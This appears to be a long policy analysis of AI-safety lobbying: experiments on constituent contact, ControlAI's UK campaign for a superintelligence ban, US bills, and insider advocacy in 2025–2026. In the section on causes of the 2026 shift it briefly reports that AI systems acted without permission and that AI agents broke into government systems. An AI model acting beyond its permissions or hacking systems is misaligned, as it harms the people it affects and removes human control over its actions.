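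These null results are also a narrow test of insider advocacy. In the two experiments with the college lobbyist, he asked every legislator to tweet, but only half received the research sheet for a given programme. The comparison therefore measures what the sheet added, not the effect of being lobbied by someone familiar. All four experiments began after the bills or budget items had largely taken shape. An adviser like Segerie tries to influence the wording much earlier, when Camp and colleagues think lobbying may matter more.

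A study by Christian Grose and others did find an effect from personal contact. Lobbying legislative staff over dinner increased their legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points, while lobbying them in the capitol building did not. That fits Segerie's emphasis on relationships, though it doesn't show whether the staff trusted the lobbyist more or just felt obliged to return a favour. His own method probably can't be tested this way, because he deals with too few officials to divide into two useful groups.

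### Who gets a hearing, and for what message

In a 2016 experiment by Kalla and Broockman, a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had given money to campaigns. The group randomly varied whether its request described them as donors or only as constituents. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when the members were described as donors. Kalla and Broockman point out that these members were not famous or unusually rich donors, who could presumably get meetings even more easily. The experiment measured access rather than votes, but it suggests that volunteers who come only as constituents will often meet with less senior staff than donors do.

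Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe an experiment on AI policy itself. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank invited about 7,300 US state legislators to a webinar by email. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral facts, and a control version only introduced the think tank. Half of the story and fact emails were about economic and geopolitical competition, and half were about ethics and social effects.

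In emails to state legislators, stories raised engagement by 34% over the control version and expert information by 28%, according to *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. The researchers regard the two as equally effective. Economic messages also did as well as ethical ones. Engagement meant clicking a link, registering for the webinar or attending it, so the percentages measure a relative increase in curiosity, not support for a bill. Legislators in states with little previous AI legislation were more likely to respond. These results give some support to PauseAI's advice that volunteers tell a personal story, and to the hope that politicians new to AI will listen. However, the emails did not test a warning about human extinction, and when they were sent in 2021, few legislators had used a capable chatbot.

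Telling politicians what voters want may also make them more likely to respond to an invitation. *Encouraging politicians to act on climate* describes an experiment in which local politicians in six Western countries were invited to a webinar on climate solutions. Information about constituents' opinions made them more responsive. An AI campaign could take local polling to a meeting, much as Segerie shows ministers' advisers a national poll.

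### What staff say influences them

Surveys of staff cover more kinds of contact than the experiments do. The Congressional Management Foundation asked congressional staff what would influence a member who was undecided on an issue. Claypool's *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence* cites its finding that 88% thought personalised emails would have some influence, including 19% who said "a lot". In the same survey, 46% gave the highest rating to a visit from constituents, compared with 8% for a visit from a lobbyist.

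Organisers often cite figures from staff surveys, but these measure what staff believe about influence. A staffer can sincerely say that a letter has "some" influence without remembering one that changed a decision. People are often poor judges of what changed their minds, and offices have a strong incentive to tell voters that they listen. The surveys also don't measure how much difference a contact makes. A visit could outrank an email in every office and still change very few votes.

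Experiments and staff surveys also rank types of contact differently. Bergan's New Hampshire paper, in a passage reproduced in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), suggests that telephone calls might work better than emails because legislators say they pay more attention to calls. But his later experiment with calls found a smaller effect than the New Hampshire experiment had found for emails. The states, bills and years differed, so this does not prove that emails work better, but it is a reason not to treat the staff ranking as a measure of what changes votes.

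After their Canadian experiment, Wynes and his colleagues interviewed political staff. According to The Conversation's *Tweets, emails or hand-written notes*, most said that calls, handwritten letters and personalised emails were more persuasive than form emails. But staff also sent their party headquarters tallies of constituent contacts that did not distinguish between formats. A form email might therefore do little to persuade an MP but still count as much as a handwritten letter when the party drafts its platform. PauseAI and ControlAI could use their contact tools to add to the tally and have volunteers spend their time on decision-makers.

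Staff may also misread the public. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior congressional staff for a 2019 paper and found that they systematically misjudged what their constituents wanted. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for information misjudged them more. In Britain, a Cambridge study led by Lisa-Maria Tanase found that MPs consistently overestimate public opposition to climate policies, even when they favour those policies themselves, according to an announcement reposted by TherapyToronto. If politicians make similar mistakes about AI, constituents can correct them. However, the people who write are seldom typical of their district, so a well-organised minority could just as easily create a new misperception.

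### Letters written by AI

Email weakened constituent letters as a sign of effort, and so of concern, long before chatbots. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* observes that a group can now generate ten thousand emails for about the price of a hundred, and that the resulting volume of form letters has forced staff to find new ways to interpret their mail. Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year, while its staff has shrunk. That averages about 150,000 per member, including requests for tours and information.

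Staff could recognise a form letter, but a language model can write a different letter for every sender, complete with a personal story, so staff can no longer treat an individual letter as a sign of effort. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether legislators would notice. In 2020, they sent more than 7,000 state legislators emails on six issues, some written by students and some by GPT-3, an early language model. Legislators answered the AI-written emails only about two percentage points less often.

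A reply does not mean that the letter persuaded anyone, and in 2020 few offices had reason to suspect that a machine had written it. Today's models write far better than GPT-3, but staff also know that anyone can use them. Personalised emails, which did so well in the foundation's survey, probably stand to lose the most influence. Staff may come to rely more on things that still take a voter time, such as a visit, or they may just verify addresses and count the messages. Offices that use AI to sort their mail may also group differently worded letters together, which would cancel the advantage of varying the text. A campaign about the dangers of AI would also be embarrassed if a legislator discovered that a chatbot had written its supporters' letters.

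### Can a handful of letters matter?

PauseAI US tells prospective volunteers that research indicates "even a handful of letters to a Congressional office can have an impact". The New Hampshire and Michigan results make this plausible, but neither experiment involved letters or Congress. A member of New Hampshire's House represents about 3,300 people, while a member of the US House represents more than 750,000. Relative to population, three messages to the state representative equal roughly 700 to the US representative. Legislators may not judge mail in proportion to population, but a congressional office can more easily overlook three emails.

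The claim is most credible when an office has heard almost nothing about a subject. Some of the Canadian staff said they received surprisingly little mail even about climate change. As the AI campaigns grow, each additional letter should matter less, unless the total becomes large enough to show that the issue could affect an election. No experiment has established how many letters that would take.

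PauseAI makes a stronger claim for meetings, saying they can give a volunteer "massive, outsized impact". Staff do rate constituents' visits highly, but none of these experiments randomly assigned ordinary voters to meet their own representatives. The closest is the experiment with the veteran in the Southern state. He was passionate, well informed and better connected than most volunteers, and he met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, but he had no measurable effect. However, he was not necessarily their constituent, and being a constituent may give a lobby-day volunteer an advantage.

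National AI law differs from the bills in these experiments in other ways. The Michigan bill had some opponents, including a conservative Christian group, but none as well funded as the AI industry. It is also much easier for a legislator to support requiring schools to adopt a policy than to support banning a technology in which the largest US companies have invested heavily. Party loyalty could matter more too. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) examines how partisan conflict can develop in AI policy, which at first appeared bipartisan. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators take their priorities from national politicians as well as constituents, and respond most to politically engaged partisans. In Westminster, where MPs usually vote as their party instructs, persuading a backbencher may change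 what they say in private long before it changes how they vote.

### From a measured effect to a law

Suppose an AI safety bill needs 51 votes in a 100-member state legislature and is expected to get 46. Campaigners arrange calls to 50 members. If the calls raise each member's probability of voting yes by 12 percentage points, as in Michigan, they add six expected votes (50 × 0.12), for a total of 52. If the effect is only three points because AI is more controversial than bullying, they add 1.5 expected votes, and the bill will probably fail. Calling members who were certain to vote yes would add nothing. Even a modest effect can change the result of a close vote, provided the campaign reaches legislators who might change their minds.

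Most bills never reach a floor vote. A bill's chance of passing is its chance of reaching a vote multiplied by its chance of winning that vote. If a bill has a 5% chance of reaching the floor and a 40% chance of passing once there, its overall chance is 2%. A telephone campaign that raised its chance of winning the vote to 65% would increase the overall chance to 3.25%. If persuading a committee chair or party leader doubled its chance of reaching the floor instead, the overall chance would rise to 4%, even if no other legislator changed position.

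The Michigan experiment measured only the final vote, so it doesn't show whether voters' calls would persuade a chair to schedule one. PauseCon volunteers were trying to influence that scheduling decision when they asked for a floor vote. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, note that few studies of any kind connect lobbying with a bill's final outcome. Camp and colleagues had to leave several party leaders out of their first experiment with the college lobbyist because he needed to contact all of them.

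## What the AI campaigns have achieved

ControlAI's British campaign is the best documented of the AI campaigns, because the group counts its meetings and signatures and Parliament publishes what its members say. In two years the campaign has produced debates, an amendment and a bill, but no law.

### Britain: from meetings to signatures

ControlAI began approaching parliamentarians in December 2024. By May 2025 it had met 84 of them, and about one in three had signed its statement. A year later the statement had 125 signatories, 93 of them in Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%, had signed.

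The later figures come from an assessment that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The assessment is not independent of ControlAI. Both writers disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped found, and that ControlAI commented on a draft.

The assessment puts the success rate of meetings at 48.5%, leaving out politicians who signed without one. Including them would raise the rate to 78%, based on 125 signatures and the 160 or so meetings held by then. If each meeting was with a different person who had not yet signed, about 78 signatures came from meetings and the other 47 were obtained in some other way.

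The sign-up rate of nearly half may overstate how many people the meetings persuaded, because lawmakers who were already worried may have been more likely to agree to meet. If 60 of the 78 signatories would have signed after just an email from ControlAI, the meetings persuaded only 18 people, or 11% of those who attended, even though 48.5% signed. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, one of the campaign's most active allies, first spoke in Parliament about the dangers of intelligent machines when he was in his twenties. Selection may also help explain why the rate rose after May 2025, although by then ControlAI's staff had more practice and the people they met early had had longer to decide. Since three staff cannot meet everyone at once, ControlAI could test its effect by inviting lawmakers in random order and comparing those it had met with those still waiting.

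Voters' emails account for few of the signatures. ControlAI's roughly 50,000 British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and the co-author credit with roughly five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Most of the emails date from the second half of 2025 or later, so they can't explain the campaign's early growth. The estimate covers only the emails' direct effect, so if an MP agreed to a briefing after several constituents had written, and then signed, the signature would be credited to the briefing.

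Emails look better when measured by the time they take. At one to three minutes each, 10,000 emails took voters between 170 and 500 hours, or between 17 and 100 hours per signature. Three full-time staff worked about 7,200 hours over 16 months, or around 60 hours for each of the remaining signatures. This comparison leaves out the work of building the mailing list, and it counts all staff hours, including those spent on things other than collecting signatures. Even so, it gives no reason to think that voters wasted their time.

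The assessment places ControlAI at or near the top of nine British campaigns for speed of recruitment, but that ranking depends on counting peers and devolved legislators. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, though it had well-connected leaders and an issue that most voters already knew. The Big Ask, a climate campaign by Friends of the Earth, is a more important comparison for constituent lobbying. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch. The Big Ask had far more staff than ControlAI, and politicians already accepted that climate change was real. But it ended in a law, and ControlAI's supporters have so far sent about a twentieth as many messages.

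### From signatures to a bill

Lord Fairfax opened a short debate in the House of Lords on 8 January 2026 and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech (Hansard, 2026). He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath also thanked ControlAI before asking what the government would do to bring about an international moratorium.

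Peers took the danger seriously but disagreed about the remedy. According to Hansard, in the second debate Baroness Neville-Jones called a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term with President Trump in office. Lord Tarassenko, who had consulted colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute, thought nobody could enforce one, and Lord Markham feared that a one-sided halt would help North Korea. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, said she could not speculate about further legislation. In its *2025 Impact report*, ControlAI says it "sparked" both debates. The peers' thanks make that believable, although Lord Fairfax based his question on a warning from the head of MI5.

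In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled the emergency shutdown amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help, and eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. It would also have made the government report on what might cause an AI emergency, including the development of superintelligence. Sobel later urged the Lords in a PoliticsHome article to take it up in the autumn, so the Commons had evidently not added it to the bill.

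On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence in the UK. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short slot to make the case for a new law. The day before, MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) had reported that ControlAI drafted the bill, and that such bills usually have little chance without government support and often serve to raise awareness. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

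Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, on 13 November, but MPs seem not to have debated it that day. In *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, Davies (2026) described the debate that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was to open six days later as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. That would be wrong if MPs had just debated Sobel's bill. Private members' bills often stall at second reading. When time runs out, MPs can postpone a bill by calling "Object", and Hansard records them doing so to five bills in a row on one occasion. It is unclear whether anyone objected to Sobel's bill.

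Ministers gave several reasons for not legislating. At the Labour conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because the country lacked the data centres and energy to build it and copyright law was an obstacle to training. Narayan refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A technology lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought the copyright argument overstated the law, since a developer who copies protected work risks a lawsuit but is not forbidden to train a model.

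ControlAI had hardly reached the people who made this decision. lgonza and the co-author count at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The group had also briefed the prime minister's office, but probably under Burnham's predecessor. The meetings suggest that briefing backbenchers had not yet given ControlAI much access to ministers, though they don't prove that industry lobbying caused the refusal.

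### Other causes of the change in 2026

By the autumn, British politicians were talking about losing control of AI far more than they had a year earlier. ControlAI contributed to some of this, but so did many other people and events.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Known role of ControlAI | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Lords debate on controlling AI | Helped prepare the opening speech | Warning from the head of MI5 |
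| 29 January | Lords debate on a moratorium | Supported Lord Hunt | Warning that week from Anthropic's chief executive |
| 18 March | Shutdown amendment | Helped draft it | Unclear |
| 8 September | Sobel's bill | Drafted it | AI security incidents that summer |
| 11 September | Letter to Burnham | Published it | The same incidents; a warning by an Anthropic researcher |
| 19 November | Commons debate | None known | Further incidents |
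| 30 November | Burnham's warning | None known | Advice from officials and AI companies; a cyberattack |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all disclosed that their systems had acted without permission, and AI agents had broken into government systems in Australia and the United States. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Breese credits his resignation with bringing superintelligence to wide public attention, and IBTimes UK's story about the parliamentarians' letter, *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026), mentions superintelligence in its headline.

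But ControlAI had already drafted a complete bill and shown it to Downing Street well before the summer, and the shutdown amendment dates from March. Without the campaign, some MP would probably still have demanded action after the incidents, but perhaps not a ban on superintelligence, and not within weeks. The same bill would presumably have attracted much less notice if the incidents hadn't happened. ControlAI's clearest contribution was therefore to have a text and a group of sympathetic politicians ready when the subject became urgent.

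The letter also gives some idea of how firm that support was. About 93 members of the two houses had signed the earlier statement, which was for regulation only. The letter, which was for a ban, got a little over 70 signatures, even after the summer's events. Some supporters may have missed the short deadline, but the lower number is consistent with the suspicion that signing a general statement commits a politician to little.

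Burnham himself warned a committee of MPs on 30 November that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it might improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) attributes his view to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and mentions neither ControlAI nor Sobel's bill. According to Self's *Burnham* (2026), the institute had written to him that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham also blamed AI tools for a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

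This is good evidence for putting experts inside government. Officials wrote to a prime minister who, by his own account, had only recently taken an interest in AI. He then repeated their concern in public and put himself in charge of a new cabinet committee on it. His proposals were also closer to the requests of insiders such as Segerie than to a ban. He wanted other countries to agree that people must be able to step in when AI goes wrong, that developers should report incidents quickly, and that independent experts should check how developers manage risks. The campaign may still have made it easier for him to speak so plainly, but his statement doesn't show whether it did.

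His words have not become law either. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that a pause was not possible, partly because the leading companies are American. Methven (2026), in *Who'll Fight for Us Fleshbags in a World of Super-Powerful AI?*, also reports that he feared regulation could lead the US to cut off British access to the best models. More signatures from MPs would do little to answer that objection, because it concerns how the US would respond.

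### Canada and the United States

In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. ControlAI says its work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. If so, the hearings are one of the campaign's better results for its size, because a hearing takes more effort from politicians than a signature. In the US, with little more than one full-time employee, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress and staff from over 90 offices in a similar period.

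PauseAI US has fewer demonstrated results so far. De Simone's figures for PauseCon in April 2026 cover turnout but not whether any office changed its position. Representative Escobar's willingness to meet the group in person was encouraging, but it came before the volunteers had made their case.

A congressional staffer told the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition that the member of Congress needed to see that constituents made the issue a priority. This supports the case for organising voters, although staff have good reason to tell visitors that their views count. The coalition reports no legislative result yet.

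Others then made much larger demands of Congress. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) likens to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

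It isn't clear who persuaded Sanders and Casar, if anyone did. Global News connected their bill with growing concern about rogue AI agents. Sanders was thinking about elections and said that "candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). The bill contains what PauseAI and ControlAI have been asking for, and ControlAI had briefed many congressional offices, but a politician can reach the same conclusion by reading the news. Because its sponsors come from the left, the bill may cause the partisan split that Elmore and De Simone fear.

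Even less is known about the origins of the AI Kill Switch Act. In PoliticsHome, the MP behind Britain's shutdown amendment welcomed similar proposals in the US and linked them to an AI system's autonomous hack. This suggests that the hack prompted the Act, though ControlAI worked on the British amendment and could have had some influence. The Resistbot letter supporting both American bills dates from 30 September, a week after Sanders and Casar presented theirs, so it can't have prompted their ban, though it could help the ban gain sponsors.

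### The insiders' record

Insiders can claim more law than the campaigners, but some of it has been revoked. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs and to share the results of safety tests. Much of the work fell to the Department of Commerce, where experts placed by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology had worked. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The government's AI Safety Institute survived, with a new name and less emphasis on safety.

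The EU's AI Act has proved harder to undo, because changing it takes new legislation. Insiders worked on both sides of the debate over the law. Late in 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. The French AI company Mistral, whose advisers included a former French digital minister, had lobbied for lighter rules. The final law kept binding duties for the most powerful models, and these began to apply in August 2025. That November the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, by up to 16 months. The proposed delay did not cover the duties that matter most for catastrophic risk.

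California's SB 53 is probably the best American example of a safety law that expert advice helped pass. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill by Scott Wiener in 2024 and asked a group of academics to study the problem. Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It makes the largest developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. The experts gave Newsom grounds for signing, but the law also depended on Wiener's willingness to try again after the veto and on the advocacy groups that sponsored the bill and did much of the campaigning. A federal law could still override SB 53.

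These successes don't show that private advice works better than ControlAI's approach. The insiders asked for less, and the politicians they dealt with in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento already meant to do something about AI. The insiders' failures also can't be counted, because a memo that a minister ignored usually leaves no trace, while ControlAI's critics can see that its bill stalled.

Anyone can read the questions in the Hiroshima process, but confirming that CeSIA shaped them would require the earlier drafts or the word of an official involved. Companies also take part voluntarily, so the questions don't oblige them to behave more safely. Segerie's call for international red lines is easier to trace. According to Hansard, Lord Clement-Jones said in the Lords debate of 29 January that he had joined the call, and he cited ControlAI's campaign a moment later. But he had co-chaired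 a parliamentary group on AI for nine years, so he didn't need either organisation to introduce him to the subject.

### The 99 to 1 vote

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. Safety advocates often treat this vote as proof that public pressure can beat the AI industry. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium, as did 17 Republican governors and more than 200 state legislators. Child-safety groups, unions and musicians' organisations campaigned against it, and so did Steve Bannon and others on the populist right. AI safety groups were part of this coalition, but most of its members cared more about children, artists, jobs or states' rights than about extinction.

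Neither constituent lobbying nor insider advocacy deserves sole credit for the result. Citizens called and wrote to their senators, but a governor who phones a senator from the same party is an insider with their own voters. Senator Marsha Blackburn probably mattered most. She had agreed to a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, to shorten it from ten years to five and exempt some laws protecting children and artists. When she withdrew her support after an outcry from the moratorium's opponents, Cruz no longer had the votes.

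The final margin exaggerates how one-sided the contest was. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, its supporters had little reason to defend it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. A day earlier, the compromise might have passed. The opponents also only had to block the moratorium, which is generally easier than getting Congress to pass a law. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and by June 2026 the coalition was fighting the Obernolte and Trahan draft.
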